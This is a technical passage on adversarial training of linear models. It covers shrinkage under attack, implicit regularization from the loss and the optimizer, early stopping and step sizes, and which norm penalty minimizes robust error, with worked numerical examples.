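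The shrinkage formula settles which is right. The relative weight of the second block is

s = (1 + γD₁/ψ₁)/(1 + γD₂/ψ₂).

The proposition assumes D₂ψ₁ ≥ D₁ψ₂, so s is at most 1. If γ stays fixed, raising D₁ and lowering D₂ raises s towards 1. The alignment then rises, so the standard error falls. The exposure also rises, because more of the weight sits on the low-variance block. The boundary error increases with both alignment and exposure, so it rises too. The expansions in the paper's appendix confirm that alignment and exposure increase with the amount of defence moved to the first block. Both signs in the proposition are therefore reversed.

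But γ does not stay fixed, because training finds a new solution for each D. The proposition requires the shift of defence to exceed a threshold to account for this, but the threshold cannot help. When the shift is small, the change in γ is proportional to it, so a larger shift scales the direct effect and the effect through γ equally. In the exponential-loss example, γ falls slightly when defence moves to the robust block, which raises s further and reinforces the direct effect. The corrected signs therefore hold in that example, but the paper's argument does not prove them for every loss.

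The paper also gives a condition for the robust error to improve. In the notation used here, it says that moving defence to the robust block helps if

ε < φ(kεu)/(√(1 − ϑ²) Φ(kεu)).

The right-hand side is the rate at which alignment trades off against exposure. The left-hand side should be ε·u′/ϑ′, where u′ and ϑ′ are the rates at which exposure and alignment change as the defence moves, so the printed condition is correct only if these two rates are equal. In the two-block example with ε = 0.2 and s = 0.7, exposure changes 21 times as fast as alignment. The correct left-hand side is therefore 4.2, which exceeds the right-hand side of 1.27, so moving defence to the robust block raises the robust error. The printed condition has 0.2 on the left-hand side and wrongly predicts that the error falls.

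With the signs and the condition corrected, the proposition describes a sensible trade-off. A classifier that has shrunk its weak block should shrink it less when the attack is very weak, because standard errors dominate, and more when the attack is stronger. The corrected signs fit the abstract of the 2025 conference version, where Tanner and colleagues emphasize the advantage of defending non-robust features.

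### Power-law spectra

Real data rarely split cleanly into two blocks. Tanner and colleagues also studied variances that decay as a power law, ψᵢ ∝ i^(−β). They used equal label weights, uniform attack and defence, ε = 0.2 and label noise 0.05. At β = 1.5 and large α, adversarial training lowered the boundary error but raised the standard error, and the robust error fell only in some cases.

They then varied β for d = 1,000, rescaling the variances to keep their total fixed. A larger β concentrates the variance in fewer directions. The first 50 hold 69% of it at β = 1.1, 91% at β = 1.5 and 99% at β = 2. When β is large, the other 950 directions contribute little to the labels, but each is as easy to perturb as the first.

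With d = 1,000, β = 1.5, variances scaled to average 1 and no label noise, the classifier w⋆ has exposure 1 and, at ε = 0.2, a robust error of 15.9%. A uniform defence with γ = 1 multiplies each weight by ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + 1), up to a common factor. This shrinkage leaves the first few weights almost unchanged, halves the 54th and reduces the last to about 1% of its true value. The exposure drops to 0.22, while the alignment drops only to 0.97. The standard error rises from zero to 7.9%, but the robust error falls to 9.8%.

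### The same factor in Gaussian mixtures

The shrinkage is not peculiar to labels that come from a linear score. In a Gaussian mixture with class centres ±μ and covariance Σ, the best classifier without an attacker has weights Σ⁻¹μ. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, shows that the best classifier under an ℓ2 attack has weights

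w = (Σ + γI)⁻¹μ, where γ solves γ‖(Σ + γI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = budget.

The budget is the largest Euclidean length a perturbation can have. It must be smaller than ‖μ‖₂, or the attacker could cancel the difference between the classes. Kumano credits closely related results to work from 2019 and 2020.

Adversarial training gives a direction with variance ψᵢ the weight μᵢ/(ψᵢ + γ). This is the weight without an attacker, μᵢ/ψᵢ, multiplied by ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + γ), the same factor that a uniform defence produces above. With μ = (1, 1), variances 5 and 0.2, and an attack budget of 0.85, γ is about 1, and the weights change from (0.2, 5) to about (0.17, 0.83). The robust error falls from 33.9% to 29.9%, and the standard error rises from 1.1% to 2.9%.

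The mixture result is stronger because the linear classifier has the lowest robust error of all classifiers, including nonlinear ones, and because the coefficient of Σ, unlike b, is positive for every budget below ‖μ‖₂.

Kumano finds a counterpart to the one-block result in linear transformers, simplified versions of the networks behind language models. These models take labelled examples of a new task as part of their input and predict the label of another input without changing their parameters. After adversarial training on many mixture tasks, a sufficiently deep linear transformer approaches the lowest possible robust error on new tasks. After ordinary training, it does so only if μ lies in a single eigenspace of Σ, meaning that all the directions separating the classes have the same variance. Otherwise, its robust error stays above the minimum even with unlimited data.

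In simulations with 100 features and ten relevant variances, a ten-layer model came close to the optimum after adversarial training but stayed far from it after ordinary training.

### Tests on images

Tanner and colleagues tested the three ways of distributing a defence on the image data they had used to look for robust features. They kept the first 2,500 principal components of CIFAR-10 images from classes 1 and 9 (automobiles and trucks), and the first 500 of FashionMNIST images, split into odd and even classes. Principal components are uncorrelated and come in order of decreasing variance, so the data resemble a power-law version of the model. The defence was either uniform, proportional to each component's variance, or inversely proportional to it.

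| Defence | Standard error, CIFAR-10 | Standard error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22.25% | 3.96% |
| uniform | 19.50% | 3.95% |
| proportional to variance | 22.10% | 3.91% |
| inverse to variance | 19.65% | 3.92% |

They conclude that the uniform and inverse defences work better than the proportional one. The shrinkage formula gives a reason to expect this, because a defence proportional to the variance shrinks all directions by the same factor. On CIFAR-10, the proportional defence left the standard error almost the same as with no defence.

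The uniform and inverse defences lowered the standard error on CIFAR-10, whereas the formula for unlimited data predicts a rise. The limited training set can explain the difference. The two classes have 10,000 training images, or four per component, so the trained weights are very noisy, especially in low-variance directions. Shrinking the weights in those directions removes noise as well as signal. FashionMNIST has 60,000 training images for 500 components, or 120 per component, and the defences barely changed its standard error.

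The evidence is thin. The FashionMNIST results differ by at most 0.05 percentage points, or five of the 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, the proportional and uniform defences differ by 2.6 points, or 52 of 2,000 test images, which is about twice the standard error of the difference between two independent samples of that size. The uniform and inverse defences differ by three images.

Comparing the defences does not require the hand-picked cutoffs for robust components, because the defence entries depend only on the variances. The cutoffs, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 20,000 for FashionMNIST, are also hard to transfer to other data. The robustness value is summed over training examples, not averaged, so it depends on dataset size. Both tasks are binary and use a linear classifier, so they provide little evidence about how adversarial training distributes its protection in a neural network.

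## Regularization already present in adversarial training and in the optimizer

The penalty strength λ and the attack term P̂Dᵢ both appear in the denominator of the equations for the trained weights, so adversarial training shrinks weights even when λ is zero. The optimizer can also regularize without a penalty, because it determines which solution training reaches when many solutions fit the data equally well or when training stops before it converges.

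### A shift inside the loss and a penalty outside it

Let tᵢ be the margin of example i. Adversarial training minimizes Σᵢ g(tᵢ − ε_t‖w‖∗/√d), so the dual of the attack norm appears in every loss term. Ordinary training with a penalty on the same norm minimizes Σᵢ g(tᵢ) + κ‖w‖∗, where we fix the strength κ in advance.

To compare the two, suppose that adversarial training with a smooth loss returns the weights w, and let s be the shift at these weights. The same w also minimizes

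Σᵢ g(tᵢ − s) + κ‖w‖∗, with κ = (ε_t/√d) Σᵢ |g′(tᵢ − s)|,

where s and κ are now constants. Both problems are convex, and setting their gradients to zero at w gives the same equation. Adversarial training thus does two things at once: it replaces the loss g(t) by g(t − s), and it adds a penalty on the dual norm whose strength depends on the data.

That strength is ε_t/√d times the total slope of the loss at the shifted margins. For the logistic loss, an example with a shifted margin of 0 contributes a slope of 0.5, while one with a shifted margin of 3 contributes only 0.047. The built-in penalty therefore weakens as the classifier fits the attacked examples better. If the training set is robustly separable and λ is zero, the penalty's strength falls to zero and the weights grow without limit, whereas a penalty of fixed strength outside the loss would always keep them bounded.

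Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, bounded the average loss increase that the attack causes for linear classifiers with the logistic loss. The increase is at most ε‖w‖∗, because the slope of the loss never exceeds 1. It is at least ½ε‖w‖∗ times the standard error, because the slope is at least ½ on every misclassified point. They conclude that adversarial training essentially penalizes the dual norm. But for a classifier with a standard error of 2%, the lower bound is 100 times smaller than the upper one, so the bounds give little information about how strong the penalty is.

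For the linear, exponential and hinge losses, ordinary training with a suitable dual-norm penalty finds the same direction as adversarial training. With the linear loss g(t) = −t, every slope has magnitude 1, so adversarial training is ordinary training with a dual-norm penalty of strength nε_t/√d. With the exponential loss, the shift multiplies every term by the same factor e^s, and taking the logarithm of the training loss gives log Σᵢ e^(−tᵢ) + ε_t‖w‖∗/√d. With the hinge loss, the shift moves the value of t at which the loss reaches zero from 1 to 1 + s, and dividing the weights by 1 + s undoes this. The logistic loss has no such symmetry, so the shift changes its shape as well as adding the penalty.

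### Tuning λ does not cancel ε_t

Tanner and colleagues tested whether adversarial training is equivalent to ℓ2 regularization. They set all matrices in the block feature model to the identity and chose the λ that minimizes standard error at each sample ratio. The curves for different ε_t still differed.

When all matrices are the identity, λ and P̂ enter the denominator of the equations for the trained weights only through their sum, so a smaller λ can make up for a larger P̂. The difference can then come from two sources. First, the altered loss g(t − s) changes how strongly each example influences the weights. Second, λ cannot be negative, so tuning cannot compensate once the attack alone shrinks the weights more than is optimal. For the hinge, exponential and linear losses, only the second source remains.

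When the attack matrix D has unequal eigenvalues, the built-in penalty wᵀDw is stronger in some directions than in others, unlike a penalty on the squared length of w. Tanner and colleagues trained with D = V for attack matrices whose largest eigenvalues belonged to directions that were, on average, orthogonal to w⋆. With a large enough ε_t, the boundary error fell to zero and only the standard error remained. The penalty removes the weights along these directions, on which the labels do not depend. When the strongest attack direction was instead aligned with w⋆, the robust error was lowest at one value of ε_t and rose on either side.

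### Weak attacks

For small ε_t, Tanner and colleagues approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two explicit penalties:

Σᵢ g(tᵢ) + λ̃₁√(wᵀDw) + λ̃₂ wᵀDw.

The derivation expands the logistic loss around zero for examples whose shifted margins are negative. It is heuristic, since it drops the shift for all other examples and assumes that λ̃₂ is positive because most Gaussian data lie close to the boundary. Learning curves from the approximate problem resemble those from the exact one, but the approximation is numerically less stable.

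A direct Taylor expansion in the shift needs neither step. It gives

λ̃₁ = (ε_t/√d) Σᵢ |g′(tᵢ)|, λ̃₂ = (ε_t²/(2d)) Σᵢ g″(tᵢ),

and both are nonnegative for any smooth convex loss that falls with the margin. For a logistic example with margin 1 and a shift of 0.2, the norm term adds 0.054 to the loss and the squared-norm term adds 0.004. Together they match the exact increase to within 0.0002.

Both coefficients depend on the margins and therefore on w. Treating them as constants turns the expansion into an ordinary penalized problem, but it ignores that the shift also changes the factor multiplying each example in the gradient. That change is about s·g″(tᵢ), which is of the same order as the norm term.

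The slope of the norm term does not vanish as the weights approach zero, so a sufficiently strong training attack drives them to exactly zero and leaves no classifier. The slope of the usual squared penalty vanishes at w = 0, so that penalty alone never pushes the weights all the way there.

### Interpolators of least dual norm

In linear regression, the split into two penalties is exact. Let the prediction be w·x, without the factor 1/√d, and let rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ be the error on example i. The worst perturbation always pushes the prediction further from the target, so the adversarial training loss is the average of (|rᵢ| + ε_t‖w‖∗)². Expanding the square gives

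mean(r²) + 2ε_t·mean(|r|)·‖w‖∗ + ε_t²‖w‖∗².

The strength of the norm term is proportional to the average size of the errors. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023) show in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* that, for ℓ∞ attacks, their bound on the prediction error therefore holds once ε_t exceeds a threshold that does not depend on the size of the label noise. The corresponding bound for the Lasso, which adds a fixed multiple of the ℓ1 norm to the squared loss, needs a penalty ten times as strong when the noise is ten times larger.

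The norm term also makes adversarial training fit the data exactly under some conditions. With more features than examples, many weight vectors usually predict every training target without error. These are called interpolators. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the interpolator with the smallest dual norm minimizes the adversarial training loss if and only if

ε_t ≤ 1/(n·maxᵢ|aᵢ|),

provided that the rows of the data matrix X are linearly independent. The vector a maximizes a·y over all a for which Xᵀa has attack norm at most 1. Its entry aᵢ measures how fast the smallest possible dual norm changes when the target yᵢ changes.

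This meaning of aᵢ explains the threshold. If the interpolator is changed so that its prediction for example i misses the target by a small amount r, the miss raises the training loss by 2ε_t‖w‖∗|r|/n to first order. A miss in the right direction can also reduce the dual norm by |aᵢr|, which lowers the loss by 2ε_t²‖w‖∗|aᵢr|. The net effect is therefore not a lower loss as long as ε_t|aᵢ| ≤ 1/n. Below the threshold this condition holds for every example, and because the loss is convex, no larger change lowers it either.

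Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a single example that has target 1 and an input x of length 1, under an ℓ2 attack. The best weights are a multiple c of x, and the training loss is the square of |1 − c| + ε_t|c|. Between c = 0 and c = 1, the quantity being squared is linear in c with slope ε_t − 1. The minimum is therefore at c = 1, an exact fit, when ε_t < 1, and it jumps to c = 0 when ε_t > 1. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the squared length of the weights, gives c = 1/(1 + λ), so for positive λ the fit is never exact and the weights never reach zero.

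A case with two training examples shows what can happen between these extremes. The inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with targets 2 and 1. The interpolator (2, 1, 0) is optimal for an ℓ2 attack up to ε_t = 0.56. At ε_t = 0.65 the solution is (1.67, 1, 0), which still fits the second example exactly but not the first. From ε_t = 0.75 the weights are zero. Ridge regression would instead reduce both weights by the same factor.

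In simulations with 60 examples and 200 independent Gaussian features, the training error dropped abruptly to zero at the predicted radius, whereas with ridge regression and the Lasso it fell gradually as the penalty weakened.

The threshold can be large. For independent Gaussian features with unit variance, targets of ±1 and many more features than examples, aᵢ is about yᵢ/√(nd), so the ℓ2 threshold is roughly √(d/n). With ten times as many features as examples, this is about 3.2 standard deviations of a single feature. Adversarial training below that radius fits every target, including those that are mostly noise.

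Ribeiro and colleagues show that, for Gaussian noise and fixed inputs, their error bound requires a radius above the interpolation threshold when n is large. The bound therefore covers training that leaves some error on the training examples.

Their results also apply to models not trained adversarially. Gradient descent on the squared loss, started from zero, converges to the interpolator with the smallest ℓ2 norm. This interpolator is also the solution of ℓ2 adversarial training below the threshold, so it has some protection against ℓ2 attacks. The effect of an ℓ∞ attack, however, grows with the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which can be √d times the ℓ2 norm. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound for this mismatch between norms grows accordingly.

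### The separator that the optimizer selects

If the training set is robustly separable, infinitely many directions drive the adversarial logistic loss without a penalty to zero. The optimizer determines which of these directions training finds, and this preference is called its implicit bias.

Steepest descent is a family of optimizers that differ in how they measure the length of a step. Each step moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given step length. Measuring length with the ℓ2 norm gives gradient descent. The ℓ1 norm gives a form of coordinate descent that changes only the weight with the largest gradient entry.

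Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction with the largest ℓ2 margin. A short argument gives the corresponding result for steepest descent in any norm, with very small steps. Take the exponential loss L = Σᵢ e^(−tᵢ), with margins tᵢ = yᵢw·xᵢ. Let u be the weight vector of norm 1 whose smallest margin γ is as large as possible.

1. Moving in the direction u raises every margin at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers L at a rate of at least γL. The steepest direction does at least as well.
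2. Starting from w = 0, where L = n, a path of length T therefore ends with L ≤ n e^(−γT).
3. No single term can exceed L, so the smallest margin is at least γT − log n.
4. The norm of w is at most the length of the path, T.

The smallest margin divided by the norm of w is thus at least γ − (log n)/T, and this bound approaches γ, the largest possible value, as training continues.

The argument also works for adversarial training if we subtract ε_t‖w‖∗ from every margin. Moving w in a direction u still raises each reduced margin at a rate no smaller than the reduced margin of u, because the reduced margin is concave and proportional to the scale of w. So the optimizer finds the largest margin after the attack, relative to the optimizer's norm.

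If the optimizer's norm is the dual of the attack norm, the attack reduces the margin of every weight vector of norm 1 by the same amount, ε_t, so the ranking of directions by margin does not depend on ε_t. Ordinary training with that optimizer already finds the separator with the largest attacked margin on the training data. With a different optimizer, adversarial training has to correct for the mismatch between the two norms.

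The table gives margins for a single positive example under an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.2. The example has one feature equal to 1 and 100 features equal to 0.1, and the weights are scaled to length 1.

| Training | Weights on the 100 small features | Margin | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, gradient descent | 0.071 each | 1.41 | −0.14 |
| ordinary, coordinate descent | zero | 1 | 0.8 |
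| adversarial (ε_t = 0.2), gradient descent | zero | 1 | 0.8 |

Gradient descent makes the weights proportional to the input, which gives the largest possible margin for their length. But it uses all the small features, which the attacker can reverse. Coordinate descent puts all the weight on the large feature, as adversarial training does.

In 2024 Tsilivis, Frank, Srebro and Kempe used the term "price of implicit bias" for the increase in robust error on new data caused by an unsuitable optimizer. The argument above concerns only margins on the training examples. If the true weights w⋆ are spread over many features, a classifier that uses only one of them aligns poorly with w⋆, and its large margin on a few examples does little to reduce robust error on new data.

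With λ > 0 and a squared-length penalty, the training problem has exactly one minimizer, so every optimizer that converges gives the same weights. The eight equations describe these weights. The optimizer's implicit bias matters only when the penalty is missing or negligible, or when training stops early.

### Stopping early

Early stopping is a form of regularization because the weights need time to grow. Consider least-squares regression with unlimited, noiseless data. Gradient descent with small steps, started from zero, gives direction j the weight

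wⱼ = (1 − e^(−σⱼt)) w⋆ⱼ

after time t, where σⱼ is the variance along that direction. Directions with high variance reach their final weight first. Ridge regression with strength 1/t gives σⱼt/(1 + σⱼt) times w⋆ⱼ instead. The early-stopped weight is never smaller than this and never more than 30% larger, so the stopping time acts much like a ridge penalty.

The resulting pattern suits a Euclidean attack, for which the least exposed directions are also those with the highest variance. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023), by Scetbon and Dohmatob, shows that gradient descent with the right stopping time has an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the best possible under such attacks. It also shows that under general ellipsoidal attacks, the risk can be arbitrarily far from the optimum.

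The growth rate depends on σⱼ but does not depend on the attack entry vⱼ. Suppose two features both have variance 1, the true weights are 1 and 0.1, and an attacker with ε = 1 can move the first feature by 0.1 and the second by 10. Both weights grow at the same rate, so at any stopping time the classifier's weights are the true weights times a common factor. The best factor is one half, which gives an adversarial risk of 0.91, whereas keeping the first weight at 1 and setting the second to 0 gives a risk of 0.036. If we shrink the second true weight, increase the attacker's reach in that direction by the same factor, and reduce its reach in the first direction, the ratio between the two risks grows without bound.

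Giving each direction its own step size solves this. If the step for direction j is proportional to 1/vⱼ, its weight grows like 1 − e^(−σⱼt/vⱼ), so the least exposed directions grow first. In the example, stopping at t = 0.05 gives weights of 0.99 and 0.00005 and a risk of about 0.036. Scetbon and Dohmatob propose this method as gradient descent on rescaled data. It is equivalent to steepest descent in the norm √(wᵀVw), the dual of the attack norm. Unlike ordinary early stopping, it requires knowing the attack's shape.

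### Large steps

The margin argument assumed very small steps, but practitioners use larger ones. Li and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent on ℓ∞-adversarial logistic regression converges to the direction with the largest margin under attack, but only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) proves the same convergence for every constant step size, provided that the data are robustly separable. Its bound on the distance to the limiting direction after t steps is of order (ln ln t)/(ln t), compared with 1/√(ln t) in the earlier result.

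They also show that this rate cannot be improved in general. Their example has two positive points, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), and an attack that can move each feature by 0.25. Ordinary training converges to the direction (0.89, 0.45) and adversarial training to (1, 0). The expression (ln ln t)/(ln t) is 0.19 after a million steps and still 0.12 after 10¹² steps, so training usually stops well before the implicit bias has taken full effect.

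Large steps can also keep the adversarial loss high. In ordinary logistic regression on separable data, the loss may rise at first but eventually falls at every step, and a large step size chosen for the planned number of steps T can reduce the loss to about 1/T². Feng and Paudice show that neither property holds in general under ℓ∞ attacks. For every T above a modest minimum, they construct a data set on which the loss after T steps stays above a constant, whatever the step size. If training continues, the loss rises infinitely often.

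The data set is a single example with one feature of size 2 and a huge number of features much smaller than the attack radius. The best weight for each small feature is zero, but steps of fixed size keep overshooting it in alternating directions. Each nonzero weight lets the attacker change the model's output slightly more. Summed over all the small features, these changes outweigh the gain from the large one.

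For T = 100, the construction needs 1.6 billion small features, and for any fixed data set the loss still falls roughly like 1/t. The construction rules out a guarantee that covers all data sets, but it doesn't show that adversarial training is slow on typical data.

Feng and Paudice measured sharpness in neural networks, meaning the largest curvature of the training loss with respect to the weights. Under ordinary full-batch gradient descent with step size η, sharpness usually rises and then fluctuates around 2/η. During adversarial training on CIFAR-10, it rose at first but then drifted downwards in all four types of network they tried. Small random perturbations of the training images did not produce this decline. However, they measured the curvature with the perturbed images held fixed, so it is not the full curvature of the adversarial loss.

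### Adaptive ridge regression under stochastic gradient descent

*Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once, with ℓ2 attacks on Gaussian data. As the dimension d grows, the adversarial risk during training follows a deterministic curve given by a system of differential equations. For least squares, this curve is the same, up to constants that do not depend on d, as for ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate and ridge penalty that change during training.

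Both follow from the regression risk given earlier, M² + 2√(2/π)·εMN + ε²N², where M is the standard deviation of the prediction error and N is now the length of the weights. Its gradient is the gradient of M² + μN², with μ held fixed, multiplied by a factor

1 + √(2/π)·εN/M,

where the effective ridge strength is

μ = (√(2/π)·εM/N + ε²) / (1 + √(2/π)·εN/M).

Both depend on the weights only through the ratio N/M, which Sabelli identifies as the quantity governing the dynamics. At ε = 0.5, the effective ridge strength falls from 0.46 when N/M = 1 to 0.13 when N/M = 4. As with the logistic loss, the built-in penalty weakens as the fit improves.

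If the ratio converges, the final weights solve a ridge regression problem with the limiting value of this strength. Both these weights and the minimizer of the adversarial risk for an ℓ2 attack have the form (Σ + μI)⁻¹Σw⋆, but μ can differ because stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate keeps fluctuating.

In ordinary noiseless least squares, every example has zero error at w⋆, so the fluctuations die out and a small enough constant learning rate brings the weights steadily closer to the solution. Sabelli proves that no constant learning rate guarantees this under attack. Even where the prediction is exact, the attacker creates an error of ε‖w‖₂, so individual examples keep moving the weights.

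Sabelli also compares two idealized learning-rate schedules. Exact line search chooses the rate that lowers the adversarial risk most at the next step, while the Polyak step size is chosen to bring the weights closer to the minimizer. Exact line search does worse mainly when the feature variances differ and when the current effective ridge strength differs from the one at the minimizer.

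## Which regularizer gives the lowest robust error

An attack of unit strength can lower a linear classifier's score by at most the dual norm of the classifier's weights, which suggests using that norm as the penalty. The dual norm is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attack and √(wᵀVw) for an ellipsoidal attack with matrix V. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2019) and Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) both recommended this choice based on bounds on the robust error.

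Vilucchio and colleagues tested which regularizer gives the lowest robust error by solving the equations for the trained classifier. Both the 2024 preprint and the 2026 version conclude that the dual norm is often the best penalty. How often depends on the amount of data, the true weights and the data covariance. The preprint described the benefits of the dual norm as "significant", but the 2026 version drops that word.

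### Unlimited data

With unlimited data, the rule is close to a theorem. Suppose that w minimizes

½(w − w⋆)ᵀΣ(w − w⋆) + c‖w‖∗,

which is least squares with a dual-norm penalty. Now suppose another weight vector had the same output variance wᵀΣw, a dual norm no larger, and a better alignment with w⋆. The first term would then be smaller and the second no larger, so w would not be the minimizer. Therefore w has the highest alignment of any classifier with its exposure, and the classifier with the lowest robust error must have this property too.

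The argument works for any covariance and any attack norm. Varying c gives a family of candidates starting at w⋆. This family contains the best classifier unless the attack is so strong that the coefficient b from the ellipsoid formula is negative.

If the covariance is the identity, a squared-length penalty shrinks all weights equally and leaves the direction at w⋆, whatever the attack. Adversarial training already has the dual norm in its loss, so with unlimited data we can adjust the training strength ε_t instead of adding a penalty. The choice of penalty matters more when data are scarce.

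### ℓ∞ attacks on independent features

Vilucchio and colleagues compared penalties of the form λΣⱼ|wⱼ|^r for r = 1, 2 and 3. They used independent Gaussian features with unit variance, noiseless labels and logistic loss. Training and test attacks had the same strength, and with a budget of ε the attacker could change each feature by up to ε/√d. They tuned λ separately for each penalty and each sample ratio α.

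In plots of the errors at ε = 0.2 for α between 0.01 and 1, the ℓ1 penalty has the lowest robust error when α is small. Its advantage comes from the boundary error, which goes to zero as α does for r = 1 but not for r = 2 or r = 3.

They also mapped the difference in robust error between the ℓ2 and ℓ1 penalties for α from 0.1 to 1 and ε up to 0.5. The ℓ1 penalty gives the lower error when the attack is strong and data are scarce, and the ℓ2 penalty does when the attack is weak and data are more plentiful. The map's scale runs from 4 percentage points in favour of ℓ2 to 10 in favour of ℓ1.

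### Why only the ℓ1 penalty removes the boundary error

When there are very few examples per feature, the trained weights are mostly noise and the alignment is close to zero. At zero alignment, the robust error is Φ(εu), which is exactly one half if the exposure u is zero and more than one half if u is positive.

For an ℓ∞ attack on unit-variance features, the exposure is

u = ‖w‖₁/(√d‖w‖₂).

If the weights are dense and Gaussian, this ratio is √(2/π), or about 0.80, because that is the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian. At ε = 0.2, the robust error therefore approaches Φ(0.16) = 56.3% as α goes to zero, which is worse than random guessing. The boundary error accounts for 6.3 points of this.

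Sparse weights have a much smaller exposure. If only k of the d weights are nonzero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives u ≤ √(k/d). With an ℓ1 penalty, among all weight vectors that give the training examples the same scores, the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm has the lowest training objective. Finding it is a linear program with n equality constraints, which always has a solution with at most n nonzero weights. The exposure of this solution is at most √(n/d) = √α, so its boundary error vanishes as α goes to zero.

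Vilucchio and colleagues instead fitted powers of α to the numerical solutions, at ε = 0.3 and a fixed λ of 0.001. Their fits for ‖w‖₂²/d and ‖w‖₁/d imply the exposure in the table.

| Penalty | ‖w‖₂²/d | ‖w‖₁/d | Exposure | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | α^0.34 | α^0.68 | α^0.51 | α^0.91 |
| ℓ2 | α^1.01 | α^0.50 | constant | α^0.50 |
| ℓ3 | α^0.86 | α^0.43 | constant | α^0.50 |

The fitted exponent of 0.51 is close to the ½ in the bound. The last column shows that as data become scarce, alignment disappears faster with the ℓ1 penalty, which promotes sparsity.

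The ℓ2-penalized classifier stays dense even though the ℓ∞ attack puts an ℓ1 norm into its training loss. The attack shrinks bⱼ = m̂w⋆ⱼ + √q̂ ηⱼ, the signal plus noise behind each weight, by a threshold P̂, and sets the weight to zero when |bⱼ| is below P̂. For ℓ∞ attacks, P̂ = εα E[yf] and q̂ = α E[f²], where f is the pull of one example. Since E[yf] is at most √E[f²], P̂ is at most ε√α times the noise level √q̂. At ε = 0.2 and α = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 standard deviations of the noise, so the attack removes less than 2% of the weights. With an ℓ1 penalty, the threshold is λ + P̂, and λ can make it as large as we like.

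An ℓ3 penalty makes the weights even more uniform. When λ is large, each weight is proportional to the square root of |bⱼ|, and the exposure rises to 0.92.

### How much sparsity to choose

The linear loss g(t) = −t shows how the best threshold depends on the attack. With the ℓ1 penalty and a squared-length penalty to keep the weights finite, the trained weights are proportional to the thresholded values of bⱼ. The table gives the results for Gaussian true weights, noiseless labels and one example per ten features (α = 0.1), with the threshold measured in standard deviations of bⱼ.

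| Threshold | Nonzero weights | Alignment | Exposure | Robust error, ε = 0.2 | Robust error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.245 | 0.80 | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| 1 | 32% | 0.200 | 0.43 | 47.0% | 52.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.104 | 0.16 | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.033 | 0.04 | 49.3% | 49.7% |

With the squared-length penalty alone, the only threshold is the one the attack creates, which is 0.06 at ε = 0.2 and 0.15 at ε = 0.5. The errors are then 48.4% and 57.2%. Adding the best ℓ1 penalty lowers them to about 47.0% and 49.7%.

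The 7.5-point gain at ε = 0.5 is about as large as the largest differences on the map of Vilucchio and colleagues, but an error of 49.7% is hardly better than guessing. In this region of the map, the ℓ1 penalty does better mostly because the attacker cannot exploit the resulting classifier, not because the classifier has learned much.

### The best exponent

Vilucchio and colleagues also varied the exponent r continuously between 1 and 3. At α = 1, with λ tuned, the r that gives the lowest robust error falls smoothly from 2 towards 1 as ε rises from near zero to 0.6. For intermediate ε, an r between 1 and 2 gives lower robust error than either r = 1 or r = 2.

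Without an attack, the best exponent r depends more on the distribution of the true weights than on the data being Gaussian, which was their reason for expecting r = 2 to be best. If w⋆ⱼ and the noise ηⱼ are both Gaussian, the best estimate of w⋆ⱼ from bⱼ is a constant times bⱼ. A penalty |w|^r makes the trained weight a linear function of bⱼ only for r = 2, so in this case r = 2 gives the best alignment for given signal and noise.

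Under an ℓ∞ attack, the best function of bⱼ is zero below a threshold and linear beyond it, except when the attack is so strong that the coefficient b is negative. This follows from applying the unlimited-data argument to each weight's estimate. In the linear-loss example at α = 1, the best threshold rises from about a third of a standard deviation at ε = 0.2 to about 1.2 standard deviations at ε = 0.6. A single power |w|^r with r between 1 and 2 can only approximate this shape, because it shrinks small weights strongly without setting any to zero. The smooth path of the best exponent is therefore partly a result of allowing only one power. The sum of an ℓ1 penalty and a squared-length penalty would have the right form at every ε, and its two strengths could change separately.

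This also helps explain why the ℓ1 penalty can give higher robust error than the ℓ2 penalty under a weak attack. With the logistic loss, λ affects both how many weights are zero and how strongly individual examples influence the weights. The ℓ2 penalty can limit that influence without removing any feature, but the ℓ1 penalty can only do both together.

Three further checks use α = 0.1:

- With λ fixed at 0.0001 instead of tuned, the best exponent under ℓ∞ attacks still falls as ε grows.
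- Under an ℓ3/2 attack, whose dual norm is the ℓ3 norm, the best exponent moves towards 3.
- Under an ℓ2 attack, it is close to 2.

The ℓ2 result only weakly supports the rule. With identity covariance, all classifiers are equally exposed to an ℓ2 attack, so the best exponent is the one that gives the best alignment, which is 2 for Gaussian true weights. The exponent 2 would also be best without an attack.

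### Sparse true weights

If the true weights are sparse, the dual norm can be far from the best regularizer. Suppose 1% of the true weights are ±10 and the rest are zero, so the true score still has variance 1. With the linear loss, α = 1 and noiseless labels, a squared-length penalty gives an alignment of 0.62. Adding an ℓ1 penalty that creates a threshold of three noise standard deviations raises it to 0.98.

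| Attack | Squared length only | With ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28.6% | 6.4% |
| ℓ2, ε = 0.2 | 37.0% | 17.2% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.2 | 31.3% | 7.3% |

Under the ℓ2 attack, the ℓ1 penalty has less than half the robust error of the ℓ2 penalty, even though the attack's dual norm is ℓ2. The ℓ1 penalty finds the features that generate the labels, and the improvement in alignment outweighs the other effects. The ℓ1 penalty also has the lowest robust error under the ℓ∞ attack, but because of this alignment rather than because ℓ1 is the dual norm, and it would have the lowest error even without an attack.

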